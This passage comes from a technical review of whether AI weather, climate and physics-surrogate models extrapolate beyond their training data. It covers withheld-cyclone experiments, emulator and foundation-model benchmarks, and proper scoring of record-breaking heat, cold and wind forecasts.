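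After this, GraphCast's forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the storm's winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy barely changed. If GraphCast had originally extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms, changing the data for other places should have had little effect. It apparently applies what it learns about such storms in some regions to others.

The experiment is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. Capping replaces the strong examples with false ones, in which powerful storms never bring more than 30 mm, rather than just removing them, so the model may simply have learned the cap. The researchers also compared the capped model with the original GraphCast, when a better control would have been a copy trained further in the same way on uncapped data. However, the capped model's rainfall forecasts stayed much the same in the tropics,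 where the researchers had not changed the data, which suggests that the extra training alone did not cause the drop.

Sun and colleagues also tested for extrapolation using the five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020 to 2023, each about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead, although its training data included such storms with up to 126 mm. A model that underestimates events within its training range is unlikely to predict stronger ones. But smoothing probably causes part of this error, and they accept that it could hide some ability to extrapolate.

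In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) describe a removal experiment for rainfall in Western Europe. They train one model on the output of a detailed regional climate simulation and another on the same output with the heaviest rainfall masked, then compare how often each produces extreme rain. If masking leaves those values out instead of replacing them with lower ones, the experiment avoids the problem with capping.

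### Climate models trained only on the past

Climate emulators are machine-learning models that approximate slow physical climate simulations. Many train on simulations of both past and future emissions, so testing them on a future scenario may not test them under new conditions. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three emulators only on simulations of 1850 to 2014. The emulators predict monthly temperature and precipitation from emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants.

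U-Net is a network that processes maps at several scales, ConvLSTM adds a memory of earlier time steps, and ClimaX is a foundation model pretrained on historical climate simulations. The researchers tested all three on 2015 to 2023 and on two pathways to 2100, one with deep emission cuts and one with heavy fossil fuel use. The table shows how much the error changed relative to a random sample of the historical period, for simulations from one of the two climate models they used.

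| Emulator | Precipitation, 2015–2023 | Precipitation, low emissions | Precipitation, high emissions | Temperature, high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | +2.31% | +4.18% | +7.15% | −3.92% |
| ConvLSTM | +1.92% | +3.77% | +6.74% | −4.57% |
| ClimaX | +5.18% | +4.76% | +8.44% | +8.18% |

Precipitation errors rose in every test and were highest under high emissions. ClimaX had the lowest errors overall but the largest increases.

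These changes look small partly because the emulators were already poor. Their errors ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 even on the historical test data, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. Agana Navarro and colleagues attribute the high errors to the standard settings, which they did not tune further, and to the limited variety of the historical data. ClimaX's precipitation error under high emissions rose from 0.793 to 0.860, or about 8%. The same absolute rise would be 27% for an emulator with an error of 0.25. A model that has learned little from the historical data also has little accuracy to lose, so the percentages are weak evidence that the simpler networks are more robust.

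The study also has no version trained on the future pathways, so a change in error could come from the missing regime or from a harder or easier test. The temperature errors of U-Net and ConvLSTM fell in the new conditions, probably because steady warming is easier to predict than the fluctuations in the historical record. ClimaX's results may also be contaminated, since its pretraining included simulations from the climate models used in the test.

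### A storm generator tested on withheld storms

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. The paper's model, StormGen, takes the first hours of rain in a storm and generates many possible continuations, which engineers could use to test flood defences. The researchers trained it on hourly rainfall in southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. For the removal test, they withheld the 96 storm windows (stretches of the rainfall record) with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

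StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld window. For a typical window, 34.4% of them came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity, and this share was not systematically lower for more severe storms.

For Harvey, the researchers gave the model one hour of rainfall. Over the next 24 hours, the median continuation brought 268 mm to two watersheds north of downtown Houston, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen tends to produce storms that are too long and too wet. This bias would also help it produce storms in the withheld range.

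The test is also easier than the one Sun and colleagues set. FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme, whereas the researchers told StormGen to generate an extreme storm, using a setting defined from the training data. Success shows that StormGen can produce rainfall sequences of roughly the right length and intensity on request. This is useful for planning, but it does not show that the model can predict which storms will become extreme. The paper reports neither a random-removal control nor a version trained with the withheld storms, so it is unclear whether 34.4% is close to the best possible score.

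Some of the paper's other results are only illustrations. Its test of whether extra storms improve flood estimates uses altered historical storms instead of StormGen's output, and its comparison with a short-range rainfall model uses constructed examples.

### What a removal experiment cannot show

The computing time required limits these experiments to a few models. Each FourCastNet model took about seven days to train on four high-end graphics processors, so the 25 models needed about 700 processor-days. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes much less computing to train than newer models such as GraphCast. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they have not retrained one to check. In an article about the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that developers usually spend their computing time on improving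 forecasts rather than on finding out how the models work. Forecasts of record-breaking weather give some evidence on newer models without retraining, and *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that AI models generally fail on such events.

A removal experiment also tests a training method rather than the finished model that people use. The version trained without strong cyclones failed on storms well beyond its training range. The full version has trained on Category 5 storms, but it is unknown how it would handle a storm stronger than any on record. The gap between that storm and the training data might be smaller or larger than the one in the experiment. Sun and colleagues used only one threshold for removing storms. Repeating the experiment with several, for example by removing only Category 5 storms and then Categories 4 and 5, would show how quickly the forecasts get worse as the gap widens.

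A removed regime may also differ from a truly new one. Strong cyclones from 2018 to 2023 formed in nearly the same climate as the training storms, and ERA5 represents both in the same way. A storm in a much warmer climate could differ in several ways at once. Researchers also know what they removed, and that knowledge can influence the model. Sun and colleagues reused settings that FourCastNet's developers had chosen using data that included strong cyclones, which is a mild form of leakage. This leakage would tend to help the model, so it does not weaken their negative result, but it would be a reason to doubt a positive result.

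The test set is also small, with only 20 suitable cyclones in six years. Sun and colleagues point out that physics-based climate models can produce records hundreds of years long, with many more extreme events than ERA5 contains.

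## Simulated systems whose laws are known

In a simulation, researchers choose the governing equations. A computer can then calculate the true outcome under any conditions, however far from the training data, and the researchers can change one condition while holding the others fixed. A weather archive, by contrast, contains only the storms that happened, and strong cyclones differ from weak ones in pressure, winds and location at once.

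In *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple system, a rod whose temperature changes suddenly at one end. A formula gives the exact temperature at every point and time. They trained neural networks on a middle stretch of the process and extrapolated forwards and backwards in time.

Predicting the rod's temperatures backward in time is much harder than predicting them forward. If the predictions have an error shaped like three half-waves along the rod, heat flow shrinks it by a factor of about 7,200 over a time of 0.1 L²/α, where L is the rod's length and α is its thermal diffusivity. A backward calculation over the same time increases the error by that factor. A claim that a model extrapolates in time should therefore specify the direction.

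Leakage is also easy when the exact solution is known everywhere. At each step beyond the training data, Yadav and colleagues adjusted their method's settings until the prediction matched the exact solution. A low error over those steps reflects this tuning, so only the predictions further out, made without corrections, test generalisation.

### What a test can push out of range

Most simulated tests use partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature or flow speed changes over space and time. Researchers can take a test beyond the training range in several ways, each supporting a different claim about generalisation.

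| Pushed out of range | Held fixed | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The equation and its coefficients | The model handles new starting states of a familiar system |
| Equation parameters | The form of the equation | The model handles the same kind of system with, say, a thicker fluid |
| Time horizon | The equation and the kind of starting state | Errors stay small when the model runs on its own output for longer |
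| Resolution | The physical system | The answer does not depend on the grid used in training |

Generalising to a new parameter value can be much harder than generalising to a new starting state. In the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, the parameter r represents the strength of the heating. Almost every trajectory settles into a steady state when r is 10, but when r is 28 the motion is chaotic and never settles. Training data generated only at r = 10 therefore contain no examples of chaos, however varied the starting states.

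Chaos also limits claims about how far ahead a model can forecast. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even a solver with the exact equations eventually diverges from the true trajectory. A fair test of long forecasts compares statistics, such as how often each value occurs, instead of individual trajectories. Grid resolution is a numerical choice, so a model can pass a test on a finer grid without having learned anything about new physical conditions.

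In *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, Nguyen and Sandfeld train on at most about a hundred simulations per system. They appropriately claim generalisation only to new initial conditions, with the equation and its parameters fixed.

### A benchmark of physics foundation models

Developers pretrain physics foundation models on simulations of many equations. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five architectures (DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon), training each from scratch and fine-tuning small, medium and large pretrained versions.

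The benchmark has eight equations. Three describe reacting or pattern-forming substances (Fisher–KPP, Gray–Scott and Swift–Hohenberg) and three describe fluids (Burgers, Kolmogorov flow and decaying turbulence). The other two are the wave equation and the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Each simulation is a sequence of frames. The model receives five frames and predicts the next ten, and the researchers also score its predictions for five more frames to see how fast the errors grow.

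The study used five levels of complexity for the starting pattern, for example the number of blobs in it, and five spacings between frames, a condition it calls dynamic scale. The models were trained on only three of the 25 combinations.

| Starting pattern | Spacing 1 | Spacing 2 | Spacing 3 | Spacing 4 | Spacing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Both new | New pattern | New pattern | New pattern | Both new |
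| Simple | New spacing | Trained | New combination | New combination | New spacing |
| Medium | New spacing | New combination | Trained | New combination | New spacing |
| Complex | New spacing | New combination | New combination | Trained | New spacing |
| Most complex | Both new | New pattern | New pattern | New pattern | Both new |

There were also three training mixtures of equal size, weighted towards the simple combination, evenly across all three combinations, or towards the complex one. Five architectures in four versions, eight equations, three mixtures, 25 test cells and five prediction horizons give 60,000 measurements.

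The basic metric is relative error, the size of the prediction's error divided by the size of the true values. A prediction of zero everywhere has a relative error of 1. Chu and colleagues measure the effect of a shift with ShiftDamage, a model's error in a test cell divided by its average error in the three trained cells for the same equation.

Accuracy varied widely even in the trained cells. The median error was 0.011 on Fisher–KPP, but one version of MORPH had an error of 1.33 on the wave equation, worse than predicting zero. Accuracy on the first frame was also a poor guide to stability. Poseidon had the largest first-frame error of the five architectures, but its errors grew the least over the ten frames.

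New frame spacings increased the error far more than new starting patterns did. In the hardest cells the error was roughly 7 to 8 times the reference, and for the wave equation it was about 9 times the reference in most cells with a new spacing. The table shows averages over all models and equations for two of the mixtures.

| Test cells | Error, simple mixture | Error, complex mixture | ShiftDamage, simple mixture | ShiftDamage, complex mixture |
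|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combination | 0.298 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| New pattern | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| New spacing | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Both new | 0.429 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

The complex mixture lowered the error in every group but raised ShiftDamage, because the error fell by 7% in the trained cells and by only 3% in the cells with a new spacing. Someone who needs forecasts at a new spacing would still choose the model with the lower error, since this ratio measures only how far a score on familiar conditions overstates accuracy elsewhere.

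The average ratios also overstate the typical increase in error. Chu and colleagues calculate the ratio for each model and equation before averaging, so a few cases with very small reference errors can dominate the mean. With the balanced mixture, the mean ratio for a new spacing was 4.8, but the median was 1.9. Dividing the average error for a new spacing (0.424) by the average reference error (0.224) also gives 1.9.

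Pretraining had little average benefit, and its effects on individual equations were unpredictable. For every architecture and equation, the researchers compared a medium-sized pretrained model with one of the same size trained from scratch. The pretrained model was worse in 15 of the 40 comparisons (37.5%), which is called negative transfer. Pretraining cut Poseidon's error on decaying turbulence by 38% but tripled its error on Fisher–KPP. Pretrained models were 2.3% worse on average, but would have been about 2.7% better without that Fisher–KPP result. Larger models were usually better, but a quarter of the medium and large pretrained versions did worse than the small one.

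The benchmark tests fewer kinds of shift than its title suggests. The resolution stays at 64 by 64 points and the equations' coefficients never change, though Kolmogorov flow is a partial exception because its complexity setting changes the force that drives the fluid. The most damaging shift alters only how far the system moves between frames, which a conventional solver could handle with just a new time step. This makes the failures more worrying, but they are not evidence of how models would perform at new viscosities or wave speeds.

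### Separate scores for interpolation and extrapolation

A network's random starting weights can strongly affect a single extrapolation result. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained the same network 1,000 times on a noisy curve of the form A cos(Bx) + Cx + D, using different random starting weights each time. They trained on x between 20 and 40 and tested on x between 0 and 50. Every run fitted the training data about equally well, but the test error averaged 67 and ranged from about 29 to 185, so a researcher who retrained until the result looked good could report 29.

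Kutz and colleagues therefore propose a common task framework, in which an independent referee holds the test data and scores everyone's predictions. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) presents a first version using the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations. Each method gets twelve scores: two for forecasting, four for noisy data, four for limited data and two for new parameter values. A score of 100 is perfect and −100 is the minimum.

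For the parameter test, a method receives data for three unknown parameter values. It then has to predict the system's behaviour at one value between them (interpolation) and one beyond them (extrapolation), given a short opening stretch of each. These are some of the scores on the Lorenz equations:

| Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy, which builds an equation from a list of candidate terms | 82.4 | 15.1 |
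| LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps | 80.6 | 60.1 |
| Always predicting the average | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| Neural ODE, a network that learns the rate of change | 31.4 | 88.0 |

A single score for new parameters would have hidden these differences. The LSTM clearly beat the average at interpolation but not at extrapolation. SINDy's low extrapolation score is surprising because the Lorenz equations are a short sum of simple terms, but chaos may have magnified small errors in the fitted coefficients. Each column depends on only one parameter value, so the neural ODE's 88.0 may partly reflect an easy choice of value. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, only reservoir computing scored above 11 on either test.

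### Accurate orbits and the wrong force law

A model can also predict a system accurately without having learned its law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a single planet orbiting a star, both descriptions give the same path, so accurate predictions of the path do not show which one a model has learned.

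Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planet positions. The model predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not trained on. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits given numbers, to find the law its predictions followed.

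They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which depends on one of the masses but not on distance. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time, so the errors did not come from the formula search.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, because it changes the network. They repeated the orbital experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear formula to read the force from its internal activity. On systems outside the training range, the readings correlated above 0.90 with the true values, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

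In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the original network's failure to how it represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random representation, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances. They trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead. Those given a long history of positions fitted ellipses, but those given only the most recent positions developed a representation of the force.

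The two replies are hard to reconcile. One finds the force inside the network, while the other argues that the network lacked the distances needed to compute it, although later layers may have corrected the poor representation of positions. Neither reply removes the practical problem that fine-tuning, which scientists commonly use to adapt foundation models, produced wrong forces here, even if the network contained better information beforehand.

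The near-perfect R² also came from an in-distribution test, since the new solar systems were generated in the same way as the training ones. Vafa and colleagues left out the gravitational pull between planets. Including it, and adding a planet heavy enough to disturb its neighbours, would distinguish a model that had learned Newton's law from one that had learned only elliptical orbits, because the orbits would no longer be ellipses but Newton's law would still hold.

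### A solver that receives the equations

Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026) are much more positive in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*. They say their solver, NOVA, allows "reliable extrapolation beyond known regimes", with errors 5 to 150 times smaller than those of purely data-driven networks.

NOVA first trains a network on a small set of solved cases. For each new case, it refits only the last layer so that the output satisfies the known equation, boundary conditions and starting state as closely as possible. This refit is a least-squares problem that is quick to solve and needs no solved examples of the new case. NOVA also searches 200 network designs and chooses the one that does best after refitting.

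| System | Training cases | Out-of-distribution test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reacting, diffusing chemicals | Random starting patterns | Geometric starting patterns | NOVA's error rose from 0.0029 to 0.0046, and the data-driven networks' errors rose by orders of magnitude |
| Fluid flow through a chip | One to three inlets | Four inlets | NOVA gave accurate flows, and the data-driven network's were meaningless |
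| Heat flow | One type of heat source | Three other types | NOVA's error was more than 10 times smaller for one source and more than 100 times smaller for two |

These results show that NOVA can solve a known equation for new starting states, shapes and heat sources. They do not cover new flow regimes, because the Reynolds number, a measure of a fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity, was 500 in every flow case. They also do not show that a network can extrapolate an unknown law from data, because NOVA is refitted to each new case using the governing equation, a step the data-driven networks lack.

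Much of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the equation. Published work often uses weak baselines, and a stronger one here would be an ordinary network with its last layer refitted in the same way. Wei and colleagues did part of this comparison. They refitted the design with the lowest training error among their 200, and it did significantly worse than the design NOVA had chosen, so the search for a suitable design contributes something beyond the refitting. Users would also want to know how NOVA compares in speed and accuracy with a conventional solver, which has no training range.

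### When pretraining hinders new physics

Chu and colleagues measured how often pretraining hurt but not what caused it. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) identified one cause in a cosmology study, *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*. They trained a network to predict the parameters of a simulated universe from a summary of how matter clusters at different scales. They pretrained it on up to 22,000 simulations of the standard model of cosmology, then fine-tuned it on simulations of universes with additional physics, such as neutrinos with mass.

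Pretraining usually helped. With the standard summary of clustering, the network needed almost ten times fewer neutrino simulations to reach a given total error. With a second summary, which is much more sensitive to neutrino mass, pretraining still reduced the total error but worsened the estimates of neutrino mass and of σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clumps.

Neutrino mass and σ₈ are hard to tell apart, because massive neutrinos slow the clumping of matter and so resemble a lower σ₈. The pretraining simulations had no neutrino mass, so the network learned to attribute all such effects to σ₈ and then had to unlearn part of this. Someone looking for new physics would care most about the neutrino mass, but would not see the problem from the total error, which improved.

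Results also depended on the method of adaptation, and the best came from including spare outputs during pretraining and assigning them to the new parameters only at fine-tuning. Freezing the pretrained network and adding a new output section gave worse results than no pretraining, even on total error, unless there were very few simulations to train on.

Pretraining on data that lack some of the relevant physics does not always cause negative transfer. In *FastPM* (2026), pretraining on fast, approximate simulations cut the number of compute-intensive simulations needed to between 5% and 15% of what was otherwise required. The benefit persisted when the compute-intensive simulations included the physics of ordinary matter, which the fast ones leave out. The risk of negative transfer seems greatest when a new effect closely resembles one that the network has already learned to attribute to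 a different cause.

### From clean simulations to measured data

A method that does well on clean simulations may do poorly on measurements. Wyder and colleagues warn that methods that work on data accurate to one part in a million rarely suit real-world data, and their noise tests support this. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, reservoir computing had the best overall score, but its long-range forecasts scored 88.8 with clean training data and −2.6 with very noisy data. With only a few clean snapshots to train on, its short-range score fell from 100.0 to −12.4. Noise harmed some methods less. For example, the LSTM's long-range score on the Lorenz equations was 52.4 with clean data, 50.8 with medium noise and 72.1 with high noise.

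Adding random noise to a simulation leaves its equations correct, whereas real systems contain effects that the equations omit. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) gives the example of mechanical systems, which follow known laws of motion but also have complex friction and damping that a simple formula rarely captures. Suppose a network learns from simulations of a one-metre pendulum without air resistance. It may correctly predict a period of 2.37 seconds for a 90-degree swing, and will then predict the same period for every later swing. Air resistance makes a real pendulum's swings smaller, so its period falls towards 2.01 seconds. A simulated test set that also omits air resistance would not reveal the error, however wide its range of amplitudes. Refitting to the known equation, as NOVA does, would not correct the error if that equation also omitted air resistance.

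Only measurements can reveal such errors. As a next step, Wyder and colleagues announced a competition based on real sea surface temperatures from around the world, with hidden test data.

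## Weather records: forecasts beyond anything in the archive

The weather breaks records every year, and forecasters can test how well trained AI models forecast these events. Researchers who did this in 2026 reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored different kinds of forecast against different reference data.

### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used the ERA5 reconstruction for 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each grid cell and calendar month. They counted any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond these limits as a record. Over all land except Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one cell at one time, and about one in 1,100 combinations of cell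 and time had a heat record. Neighbouring cells often break records in the same heatwave, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

Over all of 2020, the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather mostly had smaller errors than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four models give a single value for each place and time. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and the gap was widest at short lead times.

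The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme values in the training data. They expected probabilistic AI models, which forecast a range of outcomes, to have a similar problem, but had not tested any.

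In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers made a more general claim than the study did, saying that neural networks in general "struggle to reliably extrapolate beyond their training domain". In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues limited the finding to models that give a single value, and said they were evaluating probabilistic forecasts.

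### Why a perfect mean forecast misses records

Suppose a hot wind has a 50% chance of reaching a town tomorrow, and the temperature will be 40 °C if it does and 34 °C if it doesn't. A forecast of 37 °C will be 3 degrees off either way, giving a squared error of 9, while a forecast of 34 °C or 40 °C has an expected squared error of 18. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict 37 °C, the mean of the possible outcomes, although that temperature will not occur. Training on absolute error favours the median instead, as Beucler, Neelin and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026), and both kinds of training smooth out extremes.

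Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that the record is 40 °C. The perfect mean forecast is 38 °C. It is right on average over all such days, but more than 2 °C too low on any day that breaks the record.

| Days included | Share of all days | Average temperature | Error of the perfect mean forecast |
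|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.00 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C (any record) | 2.3% | 40.37 °C | −2.37 |
| Above 41 °C | 0.13% | 41.28 °C | −3.28 |
| Above 42 °C | 0.003% | 42.23 °C | −4.23 |

The error grows by about 0.9 degrees for each extra degree of margin, although the forecast has no cap and cannot be improved. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven and colleagues, October 2026) proves that, for any distribution, a perfect mean forecast is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold cannot reduce the gap. The proof applies to a fixed state of knowledge, but real error curves combine many days with different forecasts, so they need not follow it exactly.

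An error that grows with the margin by which a record is broken is therefore weak evidence of a cap. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, found this pattern in ten AI models and presented it as confirmation of their theorem that all data-driven models underestimate records by an amount that grows linearly with the margin, but a perfect mean forecast would have produced nearly the same linear increase.

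Scoring only the record days also rewards exaggeration. If the forecaster in the example added 2.37 degrees to every forecast, the typical error would fall from 2.4 degrees to 0.34 on record days but rise from 1.0 to 2.6 over all days. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Adding 2.5 to a perfect forecast raised its mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96 overall, but lowered it from 2.12 to 1.61 on the largest 5% of outcomes. They point out that the public also judges forecasters by extreme events. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

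Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by keeping only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Selecting by forecast is sound because on days when a perfect mean forecast is 41 °C, the average outcome is also 41 °C. HRES still had smaller errors, but this test used far fewer cases and excluded every record that either model failed to forecast. They also found that HRES caught more records at a given rate of false alarms.

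### Why HRES did better

Selecting days by outcome affects every forecast, so it does not explain why HRES beat the AI models on record days. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, attribute HRES's advantage to the type of forecast. HRES is a single physical simulation, so its forecasts do not shrink towards the mean as those of a model trained on squared error do.

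This explanation seems incomplete. Suppose HRES had produced a random draw from the correct distribution in the example. Its average forecast on record days would still be 38 °C, because the draw does not depend on what happens afterwards. Its forecasts would be 2.37 degrees too low on average, just like the mean forecast, and their typical error would be 2.6 degrees instead of 2.4.

HRES must therefore have had another advantage, such as better information about the coming weather, a tendency to forecast too much extreme heat, or a favourable reference dataset. Wessel and colleagues' own results support this. On record days, HRES was above the average of the European Centre's ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) in more than 80% of cases, whereas a random draw from the ensemble would be above it about half the time. HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble,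 so it may have had better information, but a tendency to forecast too much extreme heat would also produce this result.

### Scores that include the days without a record

Forecasters can avoid the dilemma by giving probabilities and scoring them on every day. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. For a yes-or-no event, one such rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the chance of a record is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and one who says 50% has 0.25. If only the days when a record falls are scored, the forecaster who says 10% gets 0.81, and one who always says 100% gets a perfect 0.

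The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The threshold-weighted version integrates only over values of z above the record. It equals the ordinary score computed after raising every forecast and observed value below the record to the record itself.

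*Beyond the record* illustrates this with a record of 40 °C and a normal forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the threshold-weighted score is about 1.45 degrees. If it reaches 38 °C, or any other value below the record, the score is 0.60, which penalises the probability that the forecast put above 40 °C. The score penalises both missed records and false alarms. The ordinary CRPS at 38 °C would be 2.44, mostly because it also includes the error below the record.

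Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied this score to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES. They first turned each single-valued forecast into a distribution, using a method from *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025). The method fits the distributions to a model's forecasts and the outcomes that followed, assuming only that a higher forecast never makes high outcomes less likely. If the temperature usually reaches 40 °C when a model forecasts 38 °C, the new distribution for a 38 °C forecast is centred near 40 °C, which corrects forecasts that are consistently too mild.

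For monthly records in 2020, GraphCast then beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time tested. Its forecasts contained more information about records, even though the values they predicted were too mild. Someone who compares the raw forecast with a warning threshold could therefore miss records that a recalibrated forecast would flag.

The main weakness of this result is that Biegert and colleagues fitted the corrections to the same forecasts they scored, so the scores measure potential rather than achieved skill. When they fitted the corrections for Pangu-Weather and HRES to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2020, the ranking mostly held at moderately extreme thresholds, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme ones. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) uses a stricter design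 that builds the correction's history from a rolling record of forecasts.

In a parallel test on records from 2022, Biegert and colleagues compared operational AI models with HRES, with the same starting data and reference for all. HRES scored best when only record days counted. With the recalibrated score, it was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms.

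### Ensembles on the records of 2022

Some newer AI models are trained to produce an ensemble of forecasts, so researchers can score their probabilities directly. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these models, WeatherGen (the operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast) and Google's WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble. They scored forecasts of land temperature in 2022 up to five days ahead. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction fitted to 2018 and 2019, because weather services rarely publish raw output.

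| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every member | Records observed ÷ records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The improvements are relative to the raw physics-based ensemble. A record "above every member" is one that no forecast in the ensemble reached. The share of such records is not a proper score, because forecasters can lower it by making their ensemble wider. The corrected ensemble did well on it partly by forecasting too many records. The Brier score penalises forecasting too many records, and both AI ensembles beat the corrected ensemble on it.

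In London in July 2022, for example, every member of the physics-based ensemble forecast a temperature lower than the one that occurred, twelve hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave the observed temperature a substantial probability. The advantage varied by region, and WeatherGen's improvement on records was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern middle latitudes.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using the same year but a coarser grid and lead times of up to ten days. The models were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. At two days, all four improved on the physics-based ensemble's threshold-weighted scores, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. At ten days, the improvements were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

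The results for wind were weaker. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At ten days, for winds far beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also worse than the ensemble, by about 5%.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold above the record, in steps scaled to how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. For heat two days ahead, the improvement grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the AI ensembles can handle unprecedented heat, because only 28 cases in the year went that far, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same event. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such extremes about eight times too often, so part of the improvement reflects its false alarms.

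False alarms also mattered at the record threshold. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from days when no record fell, and its score on record days barely changed. Fewer false alarms help anyone who has to act on warnings, but they don't show that the model is better at forecasting the records that do happen. For cold, the AI ensembles clearly forecast the events themselves better. On the coldest extremes, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble (lower is better).

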